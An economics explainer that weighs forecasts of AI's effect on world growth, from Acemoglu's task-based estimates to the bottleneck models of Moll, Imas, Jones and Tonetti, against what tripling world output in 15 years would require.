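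The rule still slightly overstates growth in a recovery. In the example of the false 7.6 percent, output ends up 6.1 percent above its prior peak because two years of ordinary growth are counted in a single year. Dividing by the number of years since the peak corrects for this and brings the example back to 3 percent a year.

### An AI boom and an AI crash

AI could make growth figures misleadingly high or low. Spending on data centres already adds to growth, perhaps years before anyone becomes more productive by using them. Xinhua reports an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 of a percentage point a year to growth through productivity, but only if people use it more widely and intensively than they do now.

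Investment raises growth only while it is rising faster than the rest of the economy. If spending on AI infrastructure went from 1 to 2 percent of world output in one year, it would add about one percentage point to that year's growth. If spending then stayed at 2 percent of output, the extra point would disappear, even if data centres were still being built at a record pace. If spending went back to 1 percent, the drop would subtract about a point from growth.

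Investment alone therefore can't triple world output. If everything else grew by 3 percent a year and AI investment supplied the remaining growth, AI investment would make up almost half of world output by the fifteenth year. Long before then, investors would need to see returns from what they had built.

If they lose patience, the boom could reverse. In December 2026, the OECD modelled a scenario that combined persistently high energy prices with an AI-driven stock market crash. Together they would lower world growth by 0.7 of a percentage point in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026), but the estimate does not show the effect of the crash alone. The OECD forecasts growth of 3.3 percent for both years, so the scenario implies 2.6 percent in 2027 and 2.7 percent in 2028. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano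 Scarpetta, stressed that he did not consider this scenario the most likely, 冯 (2026) reported in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

A separate scenario in the same article better isolates the AI side. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, assumed that American shares fall by 20 percent, riskier borrowers pay more for credit, and data-centre investment pauses. World output would be 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about 1.6 trillion dollars, and American growth would nearly stop. Trouble at the banks could make the downturn worse.

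Neither crash would directly reduce the 15-year total by much. If the world grew by 3.3 percent in each of the first two years, it would need 8.3 percent a year in the other thirteen to triple its output. If the OECD's bad scenario happened in those two years instead, it would need 8.4 percent.

The indirect damage could be greater. According to 冯, the OECD warns that disappointing profits could make borrowing more expensive and lead firms to delay or abandon planned data centres, leaving less computing power for developing and using AI later. Chips may also become obsolete before they have paid for themselves, which would weaken indebted companies that had pledged them as collateral. Such a crash could delay a productivity boom by years. When growth returned, the first good year would be partly a rebound, so it would again be right to measure growth from the previous peak.

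### What the early years can tell a forecaster

Someone who expects a late surge could still be right after a decade of ordinary growth, but the surge would have to be much steeper to reach the same total. The table shows how quickly the required growth rate rises.

| Years already spent at 3% growth | Growth needed in each remaining year to triple by year 15 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% |
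| 5 | 10.0% |
| 8 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 17.4% |
| 12 | 28% |
| 14 | 98% |

After five years of ordinary growth, the whole world would have to grow faster for a decade than Japan did in its postwar boom. After twelve such years, it would need to grow almost 30 percent a year, the rate that counts as explosive growth. A bold forecast can therefore become extreme if growth stays ordinary and the deadline doesn't change.

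Early growth figures can test some of these paths better than others. Two or three years of 3 percent growth would cast serious doubt on a forecast of steady 7.6 percent growth from now on. An even rise requires growth of about 5 percent by the fourth year, and the OECD's forecasts, which stay at 3.3 percent through 2028, show no such climb so far. An early recession is compatible with all the optimistic views, provided that output later grows well past its old peak. The late surge is the hardest to test, since its first ten years are identical to those of a world in which AI never raises growth. It is still plausible, because earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity, and Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags".

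Early evidence should still change the forecasts of people who think several of these paths are possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a tripling a 30 percent chance, split equally between steady growth, an even rise and a late surge, and gives ordinary growth the other 70 percent. Five years at 3 percent would all but rule out the first two paths. The late surge would then account for 10 of the remaining 80 points, so the chance of a tripling would fall from 30 to about 12 percent. A forecaster who had put the whole 30 percent on a late surge would have no reason to change it.

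## The view that AI will add less than two points a year

If the world economy keeps growing by about 3 percent a year, AI would have to add 4.6 percentage points to bring growth to 7.6 percent. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect task by task expect it to add less than two points, and one prominent estimate is below a tenth of a point. Even with two extra points, world output would only about double in 15 years. Even if AI changes some jobs completely, these economists doubt that those jobs make up enough of the economy, or that the work will become cheap enough, to raise overall growth by much more.

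### Share times saving

Most of these estimates rest on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of a country's GDP and new software lets firms do it for a quarter less. The country can then keep its books as before and still free up workers and equipment worth 0.5 percent of GDP to make other things. Its TFP has risen by about 0.5 percent. In general:

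$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of GDP affected} \times \text{average cost saving there}$$

The theorem holds for small savings in competitive markets. Under those conditions, an activity's share of GDP already reflects how much the rest of the economy depends on it, so economists don't need to trace a saving's effects from industry to industry.

The formula explains how AI can produce large gains in trials but add little to growth in the whole economy. One American firm gave its customer-service staff an AI assistant, and their productivity rose by 14 percent in the first month and settled at about 25 percent above its old level after three months. But customer service is a small part of the economy. Speeding up one task also may not speed up the whole job. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews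 and court dates.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known application of the formula is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. He circulated a draft in April 2024 and published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break his estimate for the United States into four factors:

1. Tasks that make up about 20 percent of GDP are exposed to AI, meaning that a language model could significantly cut the time they take.
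2. Using AI would be profitable in 23 percent of those tasks. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy (0.20 × 0.23).
3. Where firms do use AI, they save 27 percent of their labour costs. This is an average from two trials, one of customer-service staff and one of professionals doing typical office tasks.
4. Labour is only 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on their total cost is 15.4 percent (0.27 × 0.57).

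Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 of a percentage point a year. The later version gives 0.66 percent because it puts labour's share of the cost at 53.5 percent.

Acemoglu considers even this too high. The trials measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognise. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for such tasks lowered the draft's estimate to less than 0.53 percent. His estimate has barely changed since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as about 0.55 percent over the next decade.

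Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent over the decade, or 0.10 to 0.15 of a percentage point a year, even counting the extra investment that higher productivity brings.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs.

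| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

The differences multiply, though none looks outrageous by itself. The largest is in the share of the economy exposed to AI. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated individual tasks. The 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities people need for their work. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.

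They have a better argument about profitability. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how often American firms would find it worthwhile to automate a visual task at current prices. Using that figure for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper to use. The same study calculated that if computing costs fell by about 22 percent a year, as one estimate found they recently had, the profitable share would reach roughly 50 percent in ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent.

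Aghion and Bunel try every combination from the literature and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points of TFP growth a year. If each point of TFP growth eventually leads to one and a half points of output growth, even the top of that range adds only about 1.9 points.

Their central inputs may be too high. They imply that firms will use AI in tasks worth 30 percent of GDP (0.60 × 0.50), but American studies estimate that AI will make 5 to 15 percent of tasks more productive, according to the World Bank.

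The formula can also give a large answer. The MIT comparison also covers a 2026 study by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, which has three scenarios for the six years to 2030. TFP rises by a total of 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 3.1 percent in the middle one. The extreme scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, that firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where they could, and that it cuts costs in those cases by about 55 percent. TFP then rises by 13.4 percent, or 2.1 points a year, before counting any growth from extra investment.

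### Other forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects more than a dozen estimates, including those of the bank Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The table adds newer ones. Some forecasters publish a yearly rate and others a total gain by some date, so the last column converts both to percentage points a year.

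| Forecast | What it measures | As published | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | Just under 1.5 points a year for ten years | 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World GDP | 7% higher after ten years | 0.7 |
| OECD, 2025 | US and UK labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US GDP | 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD economists, 2026 | US TFP | Up to 0.9 points a year for ten years | up to 0.9 |
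| World Bank, June 2026 | World TFP, three scenarios | 0.6, 1.0 and 1.9 points a year to 2039 | 0.6–1.9 |
| WTO, September 2026 | World GDP | 13.2% higher by 2040 | 0.8–0.9 |

The World Trade Organization projects that world output in 2040 will be 13.2 percent higher with AI than without it. If the world economy would otherwise have grown 3 percent a year for 15 years, AI would make it 1.76 times its present size instead of 1.56 times. This figure is the easiest to misread, because the headline of 冯 (2026), *WTO：预计到2040年AI推动全球GDP增长13.2%* (roughly, "AI to drive 13.2 percent growth in world GDP by 2040"), makes it sound like a boom.

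The WTO's forecast has hardly changed in a year. Its 2025 report put the gain from AI at 12 to 13 percent, according to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade. WITA, a trade association in Washington, says the WTO simulated lower trade costs, a shift of tasks from workers to AI and the productivity gains from that shift. The estimated gain is only somewhat larger than the effect the WTO estimates for trade rules. The choice between stronger and weaker rules could make a difference of up to 10 percent of world GDP by 2050, according to Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10 pct lower* (2026).

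In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for each of 65 American industries, with the largest in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. They also account for the tendency of spending to shift towards industries where productivity grows slowly, which reduces the total gain.

The gains are likely to be smaller outside the United States. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises OECD estimates of only 0.2 to 0.8 points a year for the G7 countries less suited to AI, such as Italy and Japan. According to the World Bank, about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, but only 26 percent in low-income countries. The world average should therefore be lower than the American figures in the table.

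That makes the World Bank's scenarios generous, because they assume the same gain for every group of countries. The lowest scenario, 0.6 points, is the midpoint of published estimates. The highest assumes that world productivity grows by 2.7 percent a year instead of 0.8 percent, matching the best decade the Bank found in any economy. If potential growth would otherwise have stayed near 2.2 percent, this would raise it to about 4 percent. The Bank calls these scenarios illustrative upper bounds, and even the highest is well below 7.6 percent.

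Many institutions estimate between 0.1 and 2 points, but their estimates are far from independent, so if the shared inputs are wrong, many of the forecasts are too. An IMF study of Europe took Acemoglu's exposure, profitability and cost-saving figures almost unchanged. Penn Wharton uses the same 23 percent from the computer-vision study. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points a year rather than estimating one, citing Goldman Sachs and a paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

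Aghion and Bunel compare AI with two earlier technologies. When electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, labour productivity grew 1.3 points a year faster than it had before the First World War. In the United States, productivity growth rose by 0.8 points during the computer and internet boom after 1995. Both increases ended within about 12 years. If AI proves as important as electricity and follows the same course, it would add well under two points a year.

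### What a 30 percent gain would take

By the same formula, a 30 percent rise in TFP over ten years would require AI to, for example, cut costs by half in 60 percent of the economy (0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30). Both numbers are about twice Aghion and Bunel's central inputs, which amount to cost savings of 23 percent in 30 percent of the economy.

Cheaper labour alone could hardly achieve this. If labour makes up 57 percent of a task's cost, halving the labour cost saves 28.5 percent of the total, so TFP would rise by less than 30 percent even if AI were used in every task in the economy. If AI did all the human work in a task at no cost, it would still have to do so in 53 percent of the economy to achieve this.

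A 30 percent gain over ten years is about 2.7 points a year of TFP growth. If investment kept pace, that would add about four points to output growth and bring world growth to about 7 percent. But simple multiplication understates the gain when savings are this large. If the cost of producing everything falls by 30 percent, the same resources can produce 43 percent more (1 divided by 0.7), and growth would be between 8 and 9 percent. For growth to average 7.6 percent over a decade, AI would have to cut costs by about half in more than half of the *world* economy. Proponents of the cautious view think that is far too much to expect in ten years.

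### Old measurements and missing gains

The main weakness of these forecasts is that they rely on early measurements of AI to predict a whole decade. Acemoglu's exposure figure and both of his trials date from 2023. The trials tested assistants that helped people write, which is a small part of what AI systems can do now.

Updating only one input in Acemoglu's calculation makes little difference. If the share of exposed tasks in which AI is profitable rises from 23 to 50 percent, the ten-year gain in TFP goes from 0.7 to 1.5 percent, and at 80 percent it is 2.5 percent. If every task in the economy is exposed, AI is profitable in 80 percent of them, and it saves 40 percent of labour costs, TFP rises by 18 percent in ten years. That would add about 2.5 points a year to output growth, including the extra investment, which is above the two-point limit. World growth would then be about 5.5 percent,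 still short of 7.6 percent. To reach 7.6 percent, AI would have to be used more widely and also make each task much cheaper than it did in the trials.

A second objection is that the formula leaves out some of the largest possible gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but excludes the most important ones. This criticism is fair because the formula measures how much cheaper AI makes existing tasks, so it misses the value of a new medicine or a service that nobody could offer before. Penn Wharton acknowledges that its projections exclude new products and improvements in quality.

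Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter. He told Lichtenberg that the real way for AI to complement people is to let workers do things they could not do before, and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. But he doubts that the AI companies are building for this purpose. His formula provides no evidence for this judgement about the industry's direction.

Faster research could matter even more. Aghion and Bunel call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on the production of ideas. Better research methods could raise the growth rate permanently, much as calculus sped up progress in physics. They add, however, that discovery also has slow steps. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but people still have to test them in laboratories.

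Two forecasts that try to include AI's effect on research give results near the top of the cautious range. In 2023 Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI would make office workers and other "cognitive workers" 30 percent more productive. Because such work is about 60 percent of the economy, output would rise by 18 percent over ten years. They also assumed, without measuring it, that faster innovation would permanently add one percentage point a year to growth. After 20 years output would have nearly doubled, compared with a rise of a third without AI. Growth would be just under two points a year higher on average.

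The other attempt treats AI as an improvement in the tools of invention and extrapolates from recent investment in software, research and data. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the announcement of a talk by the economist Jonathan Haskel, puts the gain in labour productivity growth at up to one percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. This estimate at least rests on data, but past software spending can't show what would happen if AI began to do most of the research, the case that matters most for whether growth could reach 7.6 percent.

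### What the sceptics reply

Acemoglu told Partridge, in *No need to run from the robots*, that all predictions about AI, including his own, are "hugely uncertain". But he thinks the burden of proof lies with the optimists. He told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can). He argues that current models can't sense the mood of a room and often fail where a job depends on judgement. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026).

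Since then he has put more weight on reliability. In October 2026 he granted that AI models have "impressive capabilities", but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. If he is right, firms will have to keep paying people to check the work, which will use up much of the saving. The economist Joshua Gans, who published their debate as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), replied that an AI system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that people can learn to manage its faults as they manage one another's.

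Slow adoption is a stronger defence of this view because it doesn't depend on limits on what AI can do. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, because factories built around a single turning shaft had to be rearranged before each machine could have its own motor. Aghion and Bunel count 30 years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains from AI are due about now. Counting from the first widely used chatbots, in 2022, would put the gains in the 2050s, so the comparison gives little guidance on timing. The evidence so far supports the cautious view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on American productivity growth still appears small.

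The cautious forecasts are most convincing for AI that helps people with part of their work and spreads at the pace of earlier technologies. Under those conditions, even generous inputs give less than two points a year. The forecasts are much less informative about AI that could do whole jobs, because neither the 20 percent exposure nor the 27 percent saving would apply. Acemoglu's estimate is low largely because he does not expect such AI to transform production within ten years, and the formula can't show whether he is right.

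## The view that bottlenecks will hold growth to about 5 percent

Moll and Imas argue that growth could stay well below 7.6 percent even if AI took over whole jobs. They think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, and cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also accept that nothing in standard growth theory stops an economy from doubling every year. Yet they call growth above 10 percent in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline.

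Growth of 4 to 5 percent would be at least double the recent rate in rich countries and higher than most of the cautious forecasts. If developing economies kept growing by 4.4 percent a year, world growth would be between 4.2 and 4.7 percent with either set of country weights, and world output would nearly double in 15 years. The baseline is a rough judgement that Moll and Imas don't derive from a model. They stress that they are not making a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Moll has, however, bet money against a year of 15 percent growth in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

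Their arguments are against double-digit growth, so they don't rule out 7 or 8 percent in a rich country. They are still relevant to 7.6 percent growth for the world, because the advanced economies would have to grow by about 10 percent a year to raise world growth to that rate by themselves.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that would all have to hold:

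1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of what the economy gains.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology improves explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five would hold would be about a third. But they are not independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. Some assumptions could also fail only in part, lowering growth from, say, 12 percent to 8.

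The assumption of fast automation looks most plausible to people who work with software. AI systems now do in minutes some tasks that used to take hours or days, and they can work in the background while their users do something else. In *What are the barriers to productivity growth at tech companies?* (Varun, 2026), a data scientist describes speedups of twofold or more in tasks such as finding out why two database queries disagree. But such a task is usually part of a larger one, like moving a dashboard to a new data system, which also involves meeting the engineers who built the system, getting a colleague's review and asking another team to add a missing feature. Varun finds smaller gains on tasks that depend more on other people.

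Suppose half of the time on a project goes to analysis and the other half to meetings and reviews. If AI makes the analysis twice as fast, the project takes three-quarters as long as before. If the analysis takes no time at all, the project still takes half as long.

Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, describes a new book in which three economists argue that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest rather than the hardest. That would help explain how AI can solve a problem that defeated generations of mathematicians but has not yet replaced the average office manager. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders expect too much growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. This may well be why insiders expect fast growth, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

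### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

The assumption about spending is the hardest to satisfy, because people tend to spend a smaller share of their money on things that become cheap. Economists use the term "O-ring effect" for systems that are only as good as their weakest part, as Harford (2025) explains in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Most production is less fragile than a rocket, but its weakest part limits it too. If AI designed houses for free, builders would still need land, timber and electricians.

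Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the American economy around such weak links. Leaving out differences in the importance of tasks and in general productivity, output in the model is

$$Y=\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount done of task $i$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, both exponents are negative. If machines do a task in unlimited quantity, its term in the sum falls to zero, and the smaller sum means more output. But the terms for the other tasks remain, so output stays finite.

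Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, which they take to be half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. At $\sigma = 0.3$, unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18 or 19 percent.

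The economist William Baumol described a related effect, known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen, or they would leave. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. More generally, spending shifts toward things people value but cannot make more productively, and away from things that become cheap.

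The work left to people need not be essential. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned about $17.50 an hour plus tips when the average wage in India was $2 to $3. A machine can pour coffee, but richer customers are willing to pay a person to do it. AEI's *The end of work* makes the same point about live music, personal trainers and care for elderly parents. Moll and Imas call services like these relational goods. A better machine cannot fully replace a person who is part of what the customer wants.

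The same model shows how the effect weakens growth. Suppose that tasks worth 28 percent of spending become ten times cheaper, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and workers and equipment move to wherever they are most useful. Output rises by about 53 percent, and the cheaper tasks' share of spending falls from 28 to 11 percent. If they become ten times cheaper again, output rises by another 17 percent and their share falls to 4 percent. Making them free would then raise output by a further 8 percent.

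This has already happened to farming and computing. Harford notes that doubling agricultural productivity tomorrow would barely raise GDP, because people in rich countries now spend so little of their income on food. AI could likewise become vastly better at what it already does well and add less to growth with each improvement.

### How much work AI would have to take over

A simplified economy shows what weak links imply for 7.6 percent. Suppose that labour is the only input, that all tasks matter equally and that workers are spread evenly over them. AI then makes a share $x$ of the tasks free, and everyone who did them moves to the remaining tasks. Output rises by the factor

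$$(1-x)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\times\frac{1}{1-x}=(1-x)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The first term is the gain from having the free tasks in unlimited supply, which is the only gain Jones and Tonetti count in their software and cognitive-work examples. The second is the gain from having more workers on every other task. When $\sigma$ is close to 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, so there is only the second gain. If half of the tasks then become free, twice as many people do the rest, and output doubles. At $\sigma = 0.5$, output would rise fourfold, because people could also substitute what is free for what is scarce.

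For world output to triple in 15 years, AI would have to raise it to about 1.93 times the level that ordinary growth of 3 percent a year would produce. The table shows what share of tasks would have to become free by then.

| $\sigma$ | Share for 5% growth | Share for 7.6% growth | Share for 7.6% if no workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 25% | 48% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 37% | 78% |
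| 0.5 | 13% | 28% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 15% | 20% |

Growth depends about as much on what happens to displaced workers as on $\sigma$. If a third of all tasks became free at $\sigma = 0.3$, growth would rise from 3 percent a year to only 4.2 percent if no displaced workers found other work, and to 7.1 percent if they all did. The often-quoted gain of 18 percent from automating all cognitive work is therefore pessimistic for a 15-year period, because it assumes every displaced office worker stays idle. Assuming they all find other work is optimistic, though, since an accountant may need years to become an electrician and will then need tools and a van. If half of them found other work, making 28 percent of tasks free at $\sigma = 0.5$ would raise growth to about 6.5 percent rather than 7.6 percent.

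The example also ignores the cost of the chips, electricity and equipment that automated tasks need. If the same 28 percent of tasks became ten times cheaper instead of free, growth would be about 6 percent. But the example leaves out extra investment and faster research, both of which would raise growth. Its percentages are therefore rough estimates.

Past rates of automation help show whether such a change is possible in 15 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950, while the computer industry automated 4.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. In the example with moving workers, growth of 7.6 percent would require automating an extra 2 to 4 percent of remaining tasks a year, on top of the ordinary automation that already contributes to growth. The whole world economy would therefore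 have to automate about as fast as the American computer industry did, or faster. Even at that pace, the gains might fall short, because the tasks that machines took over in the past became cheaper but not free.

### How little anyone knows about substitution between tasks

The answers depend heavily on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured directly for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that when the set of automated tasks can change, capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another, so estimates of substitution between capital and labour set an upper limit for $\sigma$. Gechert and colleagues' review of these estimates supports an average of about 0.3, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. If the upper limit is 0.7, $\sigma$ could be 0.3, but it could also be high enough to make the bottlenecks much weaker.

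Jones and Tonetti find a second clue in the share of American business income that pays for computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share should be growing. Its fall is what one would expect if $\sigma$ were below 1. But this evidence covers only one input, the fall is measured from the top of the dot-com boom, and most of the period predates AI that can do a range of office work by itself.

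Small differences in $\sigma$ change the conclusion. In Jones and Tonetti's cognitive-work example, GDP rises 14 percent at $\sigma = 0.25$, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. Substitution may also be easier over 15 years than over one or two, because firms have time to redesign their products around whatever has become cheap. A hospital can't replace nurses with free diagnoses this year, but better diagnoses might eventually reduce the number of patients who need nursing.

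Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are uncertain too. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in American TFP up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines improve much faster than people do, so growth has come largely from automating more tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks were automated in each decade, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Their central estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. These numbers come from a preliminary version of the paper dated March 2026; the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued the paper in November.

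### Energy, machines and robots

Some weak links are physical. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) cites an estimate that data centres may need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, about 5 percent of the world's annual output. The world can afford this over several years, but power stations and grid connections are harder to speed up. The article warns that energy shortages could delay the spread of AI and keep inflation high. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that geography still limits the production of energy and physical goods, and that slow political and organisational change can also be a weak link.

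Robots are the obvious way to automate physical work, but tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Evolution refined human walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years but did not select for higher mathematics. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. AI's mathematical successes in 2026 are consistent with the paradox and are little help in predicting when a robot will be able to do either job.

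Even capable robots would spread more slowly than software. A company can copy software at almost no cost, but every robot needs its own motors, sensors and metal, and someone has to build the factories first. These limits would slow growth most in the first years. If robots could eventually build more robots, and the power stations to run them, the limits would delay fast growth rather than prevent it.

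### Who would buy the output

If machines did most of the work, wages would make up a smaller share of income. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that a mass-market economy must then decline, because the people who depend on jobs for their income are also the people who buy its products. This argument is incomplete, because the income from the extra output goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend or invest it, and governments can tax and redistribute it.

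A subtler problem arises if the owners mostly invest. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, very large-scale automation raises investment's share of output. The market for consumer goods shrinks relative to output, which reduces the returns that would fund further AI innovation. For example, if output doubled from 100 to 200 while investment rose from 25 to 60 percent of it, consumption would grow only from 75 to 80.

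Rich owners may not spend enough to make up the difference. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that someone with a garage full of cars still has only 24 hours a day to drive them. But it also argues that overall demand matches supply in the long run, and that shortfalls are temporary problems that governments and central banks can address. Weak demand could therefore well interrupt an AI boom, but it is less likely to hold growth to 5 percent permanently.

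### Cyberattacks and research

Weak links can make an economy more fragile as well as slower, because damage to one link can be very costly when production depends on all of them. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A single attack would probably not keep growth at 5 percent, though, because one bad year barely raises the growth needed in other years to reach the same average. Attacks would hold growth down for long only if they were frequent, or frightening enough that firms stopped trusting AI with important work.

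Research matters more, because the most explosive predictions rely on AI that speeds up its own improvement and everyone else's inventions. Jones argues that weak links slow research too, because computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That example is already out of date in mathematics, where AI systems now work out their own proofs of open problems. His argument holds up better in medicine, where a drug trial takes as long as patients take to respond.

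New ideas are also becoming harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a study by Bloom and colleagues, who found that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years just to keep growth steady. Millions of AI researchers could supply far more than that, but their number or ability would have to keep rising to keep growth high.

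### Gains that GDP misses

Moll and Imas also expect some of AI's benefits to add little to GDP. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by spending. A free AI tutor has almost no weight, however much its pupils learn. A life-saving medicine counts at its price, which may be a small fraction of what the patient would have paid.

Anson Ho, summarising Trammell (2026) in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes that technological development could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude without changing real GDP growth very much. Cost disease is one way this could happen, because the goods that improve fastest can lose weight in the average used to calculate real GDP growth almost as quickly as they improve.

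GDP growth is also at best a lagging indicator of structural change, according to a column by the economist Diane Coyle in Jamaica Gleaner (2025). People's lives could therefore improve much faster than 5 percent GDP growth suggests. A forecast of 7.6 percent GDP growth would still be wrong in that case, so a forecaster who mainly cares about living standards should use a different measure.

### Automating the bottlenecks

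Critics of this view accept that scarce tasks limit output but doubt that those tasks will stay scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

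The critics can use cost disease to argue against this view, because the reward for automating a scarce task grows as the task takes a larger share of spending. If electricians became the main obstacle to a much larger economy, their wages would soar and investors would put far more money into robots that could wire a house. But a large reward doesn't guarantee quick success. Health care and education have been expensive for decades, and both still depend heavily on people. This is partly because of regulation or customers' wish to deal with a person, neither of which disappears when the technology improves.

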